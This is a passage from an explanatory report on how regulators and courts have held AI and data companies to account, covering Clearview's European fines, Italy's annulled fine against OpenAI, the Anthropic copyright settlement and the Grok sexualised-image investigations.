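| France | 2023 | €5.2 million, for not showing that it had obeyed the 2022 order | No known payment |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | No known payment |

These add up to about €105 million, roughly half of Clearview's estimated value in early 2024.

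Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. It told the French regulator that it could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not show where someone lives. It called the Dutch fine unlawful and unenforceable, but did not object in time to keep its right to appeal. By contrast, OpenAI challenged its Italian privacy fine in court and had it annulled.

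Clearview may be right that the fines are unenforceable in practice. A regulator can usually seize money or property only in its own country, and Clearview has no known assets in the countries that fined it. A European authority would need an American court's help to reach the company's American bank accounts. American courts have refused since the early nineteenth century to enforce other governments' penalties, and New York's statute on foreign money judgments expressly excludes fines. Someone who won compensation from Clearview in a European court would have a better chance of collecting, because the statute covers ordinary damages, but they would still have to convince a New York judge that the European court had jurisdiction over the company.

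Regulators can punish Clearview's local customers more easily than the company itself. In 2021 Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview unlawfully. Such fines, and the risk that a regulator would seize any European earnings, give Clearview good reason to stay out of the European market, but they do not remove Europeans' faces from its database in the United States.

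The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add their own criminal penalties, and Austrian law provides for up to a year in prison for some intentional misuse of personal data. Noyb hopes that managers who ignore a fine will take a criminal case more seriously, especially if they want to travel to Europe. It has asked prosecutors to investigate, and they decide whether to bring charges.

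### The British appeal

In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine and the order. The tribunal held that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview served only foreign governments, whose law enforcement and security work lay outside the GDPR.

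The ICO appealed, and Clearview's general counsel called the appeal "meritless", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled for the ICO on jurisdiction in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The GDPR covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. The judges held that the company need not do the monitoring itself, so it was enough that Clearview gathered data for clients who monitored people. They sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law and deserved the fine.

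In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*). The Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026, and no judgment was known by early December. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and argues that the deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also argues that work for foreign states falls outside the GDPR. Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO in the case, replies that only governments can claim this exemption, and that a private company does not acquire it by selling to them (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

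If Clearview wins, the ICO may have little power over foreign companies that collect British people's data for foreign police forces. If it loses, the lower tribunal must still rule on the fine, and the ICO would then face the same difficulty collecting it as the other regulators.

### What changed at Clearview

The ACLU's suit changed Clearview's business more than any of the fines. In 2022 the company agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals access to its database anywhere in the United States. The department store Macy's was once a customer. Clearview had already told a court in 2020, while facing suits in Illinois, that it was closing private accounts. Its US customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

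Clearview also agreed to delete old facial vectors and let Illinois residents opt out. Under the agreement, it must screen out photographs taken in Illinois and may not serve the state's police for five years, until 2027. It has since let residents of some other states opt out, including California and Virginia, where new privacy laws required it.

Clearview's work for the police has kept growing. Schaack notes that law enforcement searches doubled in a year to two million by June 2024, while the database gained ten billion images in about seven months. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is a customer, and the Bureau of Indian Affairs uses Clearview to look for missing people (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). By December 1, 2026, House Democrats were questioning Clearview and 11 other Homeland Security contractors about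 their use of personal data and their safeguards (International Business Times UK, *Palantir, Clearview AI, and 10 Other DHS Tech Firms Face Questions*).

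## Italy's annulled fine against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for four weeks in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million the following year. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine because, by the time the Garante issued it, OpenAI's case fell under the Irish regulator's jurisdiction. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. OpenAI made its main changes to ChatGPT because of the ban, more than a year before the fine.

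### The breach and the ban

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On March 20, 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. OpenAI fixed it that day and emailed everyone the bug might have affected, including 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

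Press reports about the bug led the Garante to examine the whole service. On March 30 it issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there. The Garante said that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on that data, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that some of ChatGPT's answers about people were inaccurate.

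On April 11 the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI took nine steps, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. By then OpenAI had published a notice about its use of personal data in training and a form Europeans could use to object to it. Users could keep their conversations out of training, and new users had to give a date of birth. OpenAI later hired the company Yoti to verify the ages of users in Italy from a selfie, an identity document or a credit card.

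Two of the nine steps caused more trouble. The Garante wanted people to be able to correct false information about themselves. OpenAI replied that it corrected errors where it could, for instance by further training, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. The Garante had also ordered a publicity campaign across Italian media and required OpenAI to agree the content with it in advance. OpenAI instead gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two newspapers without consulting the Garante, which objected.

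### What the Garante punished

The Garante formally charged OpenAI in January 2024 and adopted its decision on November 2. It found five violations.

| Violation | The Garante's case | OpenAI's defence |
|---|---|---|
| No proven legal basis for training | OpenAI could not show that it had chosen one before it began using people's data | The GDPR did not apply to it before ChatGPT's release, and it began documenting its legal basis in January 2023 |
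| Lack of transparency | The privacy policy was only in English, was hard to find when signing up, and left out people who did not use ChatGPT | It had published more than 170 posts, papers and other items about its work since 2016 |
| Unreported data breach | OpenAI notified the Irish regulator but not the Italian one | It assumed in good faith that Ireland would share the information |
| No age checks | Children could sign up freely, although the terms set a minimum age of 13 and required parental permission under 18 | Neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification |
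| No proper publicity campaign | OpenAI did not carry out the campaign ordered in April 2023 | The Garante had not investigated or explained this charge adequately |

The first violation the Garante found was that OpenAI had started training without being able to show that it had chosen any legal basis. The GDPR requires one, such as consent, a contract, or a legitimate interest that people's own rights do not outweigh. The Garante did not rule that OpenAI needed consent to train on public web pages, and in April 2023 it had let the company choose between consent and legitimate interest for its users' data.

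None of the five violations concerned the effects of ChatGPT's answers on people. The Garante mentioned the risk that children would receive unsuitable answers, but it did not have to show that any child had. It had given inaccurate answers as one reason for the ban, but it did not punish OpenAI for them.

Besides the €15 million fine, the Garante ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate". In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the legal scholar Theodore Christakis thought the violations hard to dispute but questioned the amount. The fine was three-quarters the size of the one Italy had imposed on Clearview for mass biometric surveillance.

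### How the case came to belong to Ireland

The GDPR applies across the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Without a rule for dividing the work, regulators in 30 countries could investigate the same company for the same conduct.

The one-stop-shop rule prevents this for companies with an establishment (a real and stable place of business) in the area. If a company's use of data affects people in several countries, the regulator in the country where it has its main or only establishment becomes the lead authority. That regulator investigates and drafts a decision, the others can object, and the European Data Protection Board settles any remaining dispute. In 2021, for example, the Irish regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million after the board required it to increase the fine in its draft decision.

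A company with no establishment in the European Economic Area has no lead authority, so every national regulator there can act against it. This is why four EU countries could each fine Clearview, and OpenAI was in the same position when Italy banned ChatGPT.

OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, four days after the data breach. It opened a Dublin office that September and told European users that the subsidiary would provide ChatGPT to them from February 15, 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. That day, Ireland's Data Protection Commission notified OpenAI that it recognised the subsidiary as the company's establishment. The Garante had brought its charges 20 days earlier, and it took more than eight months to issue the fine.

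The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that gains an EU establishment in the middle of a case. Judge Damiana Colla of the Court of Rome relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which she treated as authoritative guidance although it is not binding legislation (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already made a final decision. Colla accepted that the Garante, Italy's regulator, had opened its case lawfully but held that it should have sent the file to the Irish regulator in February 2024. This objection would have failed if the Garante had issued the fine before February 15.

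The Garante argued that the transfer rule covers only ongoing violations. It had sent Ireland its material on those and kept the cases it considered finished, such as the failure to report the breach. It cited the board's statement that the issue "mainly" concerns continuing violations. Colla replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". In her reading, the board had simply noted that a company is more likely to gain an establishment during a long violation than during a short one.

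Her broader reason was legal certainty. Suppose a company fails to report a breach, publishes a misleading privacy notice for a year and still trains its models on unlawfully collected data. Under the Garante's approach, Italy would keep the first violation, Ireland would take the third, and the two might disagree about the second. A court would have to analyse each violation to determine which regulator could investigate it. The date of the final decision provides a clear test. Colla added that other regulators investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

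She also found that no exception to the one-stop-shop rule applied to the fine. The exceptions let a national regulator act if a case substantially affects people only in its own country, if the lead authority declines to handle it, or if urgent provisional measures are necessary. Her ruling did not cancel the 2023 ban, which the Garante had imposed when OpenAI had no recognised establishment.

OpenAI had raised nine other objections, including several to the violations themselves, but Colla did not need to examine them. OpenAI never paid the fine, which the court had suspended in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. The judgment cancelled that guarantee and annulled the order for an information campaign.

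### Whether any regulator can still act

Christakis and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer, object in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did when it launched ChatGPT. A lead authority has power over a company because the company is established in its country, and they doubt that this power covers conduct that ended before the company was established there. The clearest example is the data breach, which OpenAI had 72 hours to report. That period ended the day before its Irish subsidiary was created.

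They also apply the ruling to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no establishment in the EU, which about a dozen European regulators are investigating. If DeepSeek gained a recognised establishment a month before one of those regulators fined it, that fine and every other pending case would fail. A foreign company could deliberately launch without an establishment, then open one in a country of its choice once a fine seemed likely. Colla did not find that OpenAI had done this, and wanting to deal with one regulator instead of 30 is an ordinary reason to open an office in Dublin.

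*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, takes the opposite view of Ireland's powers. It describes the case as only moving to another regulator and expects the Irish regulator to take up the same allegations. The 2019 opinion offers some support, since it refers to the transfer of "any" pending case, and there would be little point in sending Ireland a case that it could not decide. But Colla did not explain where Ireland would get the power to rule on conduct that has already ended. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to answer that question.

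The Garante could take the case to Italy's supreme court, the Corte di Cassazione. Digital Policy Alert's case timeline, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026), listed no appeal as of late November 2026. Without an appeal, the alleged violations will remain unproven in court. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon but largely upheld the findings of violations, so the regulator there can reconsider the penalty.

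No Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch was known by early December 2026. The *Annual Report 2025* of Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three new inquiries, including one into AI training at X, but none into OpenAI. The Commission does deal with OpenAI in other ways, such as recording the amicable settlement in May 2025 of a complaint first lodged with the Dutch regulator (*Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022*, 2025).

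Critics doubt that Ireland will be strict. The privacy group noyb accuses it of failing to enforce the GDPR against large American technology companies, though Ireland fined the Chinese-owned TikTok about €530 million in 2025. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports both the accusation and the fine. It also reports that Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that the early ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

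### What regulators obtained without a lasting fine

OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT lasted longer than the legal case that prompted them. Christakis credits the Italian ban with the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age checks. He thinks investigations elsewhere in Europe added to the pressure on AI companies to set up European offices and appoint data protection officers. The Irish regulator later reviewed the privacy risks of ChatGPT Agent and secured clearer information for users before the product's European launch in July 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

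Meta made a larger concession. In June 2024, after pressure from the Irish regulator, it paused a plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in Europe. When it began training in May 2025, it gave users clearer notices and a better way to object. It also removed identifying details from the data and filtered the models' outputs. The Irish regulator has not declared the revised plan lawful.

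In August 2024 the regulator made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot. X agreed to a permanent halt, and the case ended that September. The agreement did not settle whether the training had been lawful, and in 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts for Grok, as Quinn reported in *Irish Watchdog Probes X Over AI ‘Data Grab’*.

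Regulators had more influence over these companies than over Clearview because all three had European users to lose. A ban also takes effect at once, whereas OpenAI postponed paying its fine until a court annulled it. But negotiated changes mostly affect what a company does next. They brought no compensation for people whose data OpenAI had already used, and they gave other developers no ruling on what the law requires. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to clarify that AI training can use legitimate interest as its legal basis, which would address part of that uncertainty.

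### The fine on Character.AI

On July 9, 2026, the Garante announced a €158,000 fine against Character Technologies, the American company behind Character.AI, which lets users, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. According to Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report, the company's privacy notices were inadequate, and it was late in assessing the service's privacy risks and appointing a representative in the EU. The Garante also found weaknesses in the service's age checks and safeguards for minors.

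The GDPR requires only companies with no establishment in the EU to appoint a representative. Character.AI therefore probably had no lead authority, and Italy could act alone, as it had against OpenAI in 2023. The fine was about one ninety-fifth of OpenAI's and rested on similar failures. The reported violations concerned notices, paperwork and protections for children, and the Garante did not have to show that a conversation with a character had harmed anyone.

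## The $1.5 billion copyright settlement with Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. A judge had already ruled that training Claude on books was lawful, and Anthropic's legal problem was how it had obtained them. The money began reaching authors in late November 2026. By contrast, there is no sign that Clearview has paid its European fines, and OpenAI had its Italian fine annulled.

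### Copyright remedies and the fair-use defence

Copyright gives the owner of a book, song or photograph control over who may copy it. In the United States, an owner who proves infringement can claim their actual loss and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages instead. Statutory damages usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, however many copies the infringer made. A court may award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer reasonably believed it was not infringing. Owners can normally claim statutory damages only if they registered the work with the US Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication.

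Courts can also issue injunctions and order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether they could order a company to destroy an AI model, as the FTC's deletion orders do, depends partly on whether the model counts as a copy.

The main defence in AI cases is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. They call a use transformative if its purpose differs from the original's, which favours the defendant. For example, an appeals court held in 2015 that Google could scan whole library books to build a search tool that showed readers only short snippets.

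### Three uses of the same books

Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in early 2021, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). That June, he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis, a pirate library. In July 2022, Anthropic downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror, another pirate library, which had copied Z-Library before the FBI shut that site down. One employee wrote "zlibrary my beloved" when the files became available, according to the same court's *Order on Class Certification*.

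Anthropic could have bought the books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called "legal/practice/business slog". The company later became wary of training on pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept them. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project. He emailed a few publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, which contractors cut up, scanned and threw away.

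Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, assessing training, scanning and the pirated library separately.

| What Anthropic did | Purpose | Nature of the works | Amount copied | Market effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models on books | For | Against | For | For | Fair use |
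| Scanned printed books it had bought | For | Against | For | Neutral | Fair use |
| Kept a library of pirated books | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not fair use |

Alsup called training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person reading many books and then writing something new. He assumed, as the authors contended, that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. This did not change the result, because the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users copies of their work. Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public.

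The authors also argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. He distinguished a Delaware case in which a company had trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' material to compete with Thomson Reuters' own search tool. The judge in that case had rejected fair use, and the company appealed.

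Anthropic argued that the same defence should cover the pirated books because it had downloaded them to train models. Alsup disagreed because the company had kept books even after deciding never to train on them, and hundreds of engineers could use them for other things. Anthropic also argued that it could have borrowed the books or bought used copies without paying the authors anything. Alsup answered that it had done neither when it built the library. Buying a copy later would not cancel its liability, although it might reduce the damages.

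Copyright owners disliked the first part of the ruling. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* objects that Alsup dealt too quickly with the effect on the market, which it considers the most important fair use factor.

### Why Anthropic settled

Anthropic had pirated six books by the three authors who sued, so on their own they could have won at most $900,000 in statutory damages. The possible damages rose on July 17, 2025, when Alsup let them represent other copyright owners in a class action. Courts had historically been sceptical of class actions over intellectual property, as White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025) notes, partly because each work may raise its own questions about ownership.

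Alsup compared Anthropic's conduct to the mass copying of music on Napster. He also rejected its argument that the potential damages were too large for a class action, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025). Law360 reported that Anthropic asked an appeals court to intervene, complaining of a class "threatening hundreds of billions of dollars in statutory damages". Five million books at $150,000 each would come to $750 billion.

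The actual class was much smaller. It covered only books from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror that had a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration. After the lawyers removed duplicates and ineligible titles, 482,460 works remained.

| Award per work | When it would apply | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Anthropic reasonably believed its copying was lawful | $96 million |
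| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement was about four times the ordinary minimum but only 2% of the maximum. To see why a company might accept it, suppose Anthropic's lawyers saw a 20% chance of winning outright, a 50% chance of paying $750 per work, a 25% chance of paying $5,000 and a 5% chance of paying $30,000. The probability-weighted average is $3,125 per work, or about $1.5 billion in total. Nearly half of that comes from the 5% chance of paying $30,000 per work. That award, though only a fifth of the maximum, would have exceeded the $13 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in September 2025.

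The messages about avoiding "slog" would have made it harder to persuade a jury that Anthropic had acted innocently. The trial was set for December 1, 2025, which left little time, and the two sides signed an outline agreement on August 25.

The authors also had reasons to settle. Alsup thought they had a strong case on the downloading, but he noted in the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) that they could still lose at trial or on appeal. Disputes over who owned particular books might have broken up the class, and a judge could have reduced an excessive jury award.

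### Who received the money, and what Anthropic destroyed

Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025 and later retired. In May 2026, his successor on the case, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, declined to approve it until she had more detail about the lawyers' fees. She approved it on July 20, in an *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By then owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, an exceptionally high rate for a class action. The owners of 1,802 works had opted out.

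The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million, then $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín gave them about $101.6 million and cut the extra payment for each lead claimant from $50,000 to $15,000. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that these cuts left about $3,127 for each claimed work, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

Authors may not keep all of that. If a publisher still holds the rights to a book, the publisher and author usually get half each, while an author who has recovered the rights keeps everything. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, which would bring the company about $21 million at $1,500 each. Many authors resented the split. One complained online that a publisher had failed to register three of their books, which cost them about $4,500, and would still take half of the payment for two others.

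Owners of unregistered books received nothing, although Anthropic may have copied their work in the same way. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that foreign authors and publishers are less likely to have registered in the United States. Owners excluded from the settlement keep the right to sue, but without registration they would generally have to prove their actual loss, which for one pirated copy may be little more than the price of the book.

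The first payments were due in the week of November 23, 2026, and would cover about 70% of each award, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. Faisal (2026) reported that week in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that authors were receiving them. The first instalment was $2,203.56 per book, so an author sharing equally with a publisher would get about $1,100.

Anthropic had deposited $1.05 billion by September and originally had until September 2027 to pay the remaining $450 million. Its IPO in November made that sum due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

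Appeals did not stop the first payments. In August, two groups of law firms appealed only the lawyers' fees, as Mealey's reported in *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). A class member filed another appeal on August 31, objecting to the exclusion of unregistered books and to the size of the payments.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate libraries and any copies of them, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. It could keep the scans of books it had bought and did not have to delete or retrain any model. One objector asked for models to be deleted, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that this was outside the settlement's scope.

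She cited Anthropic's statement that it had not used any part of the two collections to train a commercially released language model. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained various models on portions of the pirated collections, so if the statement is true, those models must have been for research or internal use. The statement does not mention Books3, which the settlement did not cover.

In return, class members gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but kept any claims about Claude's output and about conduct on or after August 25, 2025. The settlement does not license Anthropic to train on their books in future, as Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing the class, explained in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). But under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic would not need a licence to train on a copy it had bought.

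### How other courts have treated training

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria treated the downloading as part of training and judged it by the same transformative purpose. He was more sympathetic than Alsup to the argument about competition, and thought a flood of AI-written books could often harm the market enough to defeat fair use. He considered Alsup's comparison with teaching children to write a poor one because no child can produce books on that scale. The authors lost because they had offered almost no evidence of this market harm. Chhabria left undecided their claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them, and an appeal ordinarily has to wait until the whole case is decided.

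In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The judges held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in its models and by giving them to users through ChatGPT. EU law permits some copying for text and data mining, but they found that this did not cover storing lyrics in a model. They held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs, and ordered it to stop the infringement, disclose information and pay damages. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

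A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view of what a model contains. Getty Images had sued Stability AI over photographs used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that distributing the model there was like importing pirated goods. Judge Joanna Smith rejected that argument because the model did not store copies of the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about generated images that bore its watermark. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

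The evidence differed in the two European cases. GEMA could show ChatGPT reciting the songs, while Getty had dropped its copyright claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs. But the courts' disagreement over whether a model contains copies could affect remedies. A court has a stronger reason to restrict or destroy a model if it contains infringing copies. Alsup did not have to decide whether the models contained copies, because he thought training was fair use even if they did.

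### Suits after the settlement

Neither the settlement nor Alsup's fair-use ruling binds other courts. Claimants had filed about 47 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by the end of June 2025, according to White & Case. The settlement gave others an idea of what such claims might be worth.

Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who opted out, including the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, have sued separately. They give up a fairly certain payment of about $3,000 per book for the chance to win up to $150,000. If the owners of all 1,802 excluded works sued and won the maximum, Anthropic would owe about another $270 million.

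Three music publishers, Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO, sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. They sued again in January 2026, accusing it of pirating songbooks and other material covering more than 20,000 songs. They learned of the downloading through the *Bartz* case. At $150,000 per song, the damages would be more than $3 billion, twice what Anthropic agreed to pay for over 480,000 books.

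News organisations led by the *New York Times* are suing OpenAI in New York. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give them 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which they wanted to search for text taken from their articles. OpenAI had objected that this would invade its users' privacy.

### Can copyright keep AI companies in check?

Some people hope that copyright suits will restrain AI companies more generally. Few other private claims expose companies to such large sums, because copyright owners can combine hundreds of thousands of claims for statutory damages. Like deletion orders, damages of that size give companies a reason to record where their data came from.

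Lawsuits also force companies to disclose internal records. The public learned about Anthropic's pirated library from documents and testimony in *Bartz*, and the music publishers then used that information. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in their Axios column *Behind the Curtain* that no industry has taken so much copyrighted work and left so much proof. They imagine a lawyer reading OpenAI's own files to a jury, about training on a pirated library, renaming it and then deleting it. They think the courts may become the industry's most powerful regulator.

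The threat of a suit also gives copyright owners bargaining power. Turvey could let his talks with publishers lapse in 2024 because Anthropic had a cheaper alternative. A publisher negotiating today could ask for payment, credit or limits on how a model reproduces its books. But that power may be weak if other courts follow Alsup, who held that authors have no right to a market in licences for training. Chhabria's view of competition would give copyright owners more bargaining power.

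Copyright is limited as a general check on AI harms, first because only copyright owners can sue. The woman who bled after taking ibuprofen has no copyright claim against the chatbot company. Most of the people in Clearview's database probably have none either, since the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. People can use copyright notices to get intimate images of themselves removed, but usually only if they took the picture.

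A company can avoid copyright liability by paying for its data, possibly without the author's permission, and this doesn't require making its product any safer. If used copies cost $10 each, Anthropic could have bought one of every book on the settlement list for about $4.8 million, plus the cost of scanning them. The authors would have received nothing from those sales. The settlement cost about 310 times the price of those copies, which gives other developers a strong reason to buy their books. It doesn't give them a reason to test their models for dangerous medical advice.

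Copyright damages depend little on how dangerous an AI system is. Suppose a company trains a grammar checker on 500,000 pirated novels. If it loses a copyright suit, it would ordinarily owe at least $375 million, even if the product never hurts anyone. A company that licensed all its training data would owe nothing under copyright law, even if its chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking essential medicine and the user died.

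Copyright can therefore make training data more expensive and expose how companies obtained it, but it is a poor substitute for rules about what AI systems do. It may not even handle outputs that copy protected works well. *AI and Copyright Law* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), by a University of Texas law professor, argues that developers liable for every infringing output would block many legitimate uses. It also argues that requiring them only to respond to complaints would be too lenient, because they can reduce infringement when they design a system. It proposes judging their design choices by a negligence standard, which US copyright law currently lacks.

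## Sexual images of real people made with AI

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used the chatbot Grok to make an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, many of them from photographs of real women. Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok and owned X. By early December, British and EU regulators were still investigating, and no court is known to have held xAI liable. Most of the women probably had no copyright claim, unlike the authors who sued Anthropic.

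### What Grok produced and what xAI changed

On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit photographs with Grok. Users could type "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", SpaceDaily reported, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, produced a higher estimate that also included men and children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between December 29 and January 9 (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded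 X with millions of sexualized images*). That implies about three million sexualised images in total, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The center also did not separate edited photographs from pictures that users created from text alone. The figure of three million is therefore not a count of victims, and many of the images were probably legal.

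X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and on January 14 restricted edits that undressed people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still allowed such edits afterward. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic adds that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in a stock market filing.

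### Investigations and lawsuits so far

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom dropped the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content so it could focus on illegal images (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026)). It made no finding on the dropped parts, and it had not yet issued even a provisional decision in the case.

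Ofcom is investigating the social network X, but it has little power over the separate Grok app. The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act usually doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user in private. It does cover such pictures if they are pornographic, but then it only requires age checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK privacy regulator, is investigating X and xAI, and is looking at whether xAI built in adequate safeguards.

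Jess Asato, a Labour MP, sued xAI in the High Court in June 2026. After she criticised Musk and Grok, users used Grok to make images of her, including a video that she says showed her being chloroformed before a sexual assault. She wants damages and an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making such images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

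The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X should have included Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. The Commission had not decided the case when she wrote on December 3.

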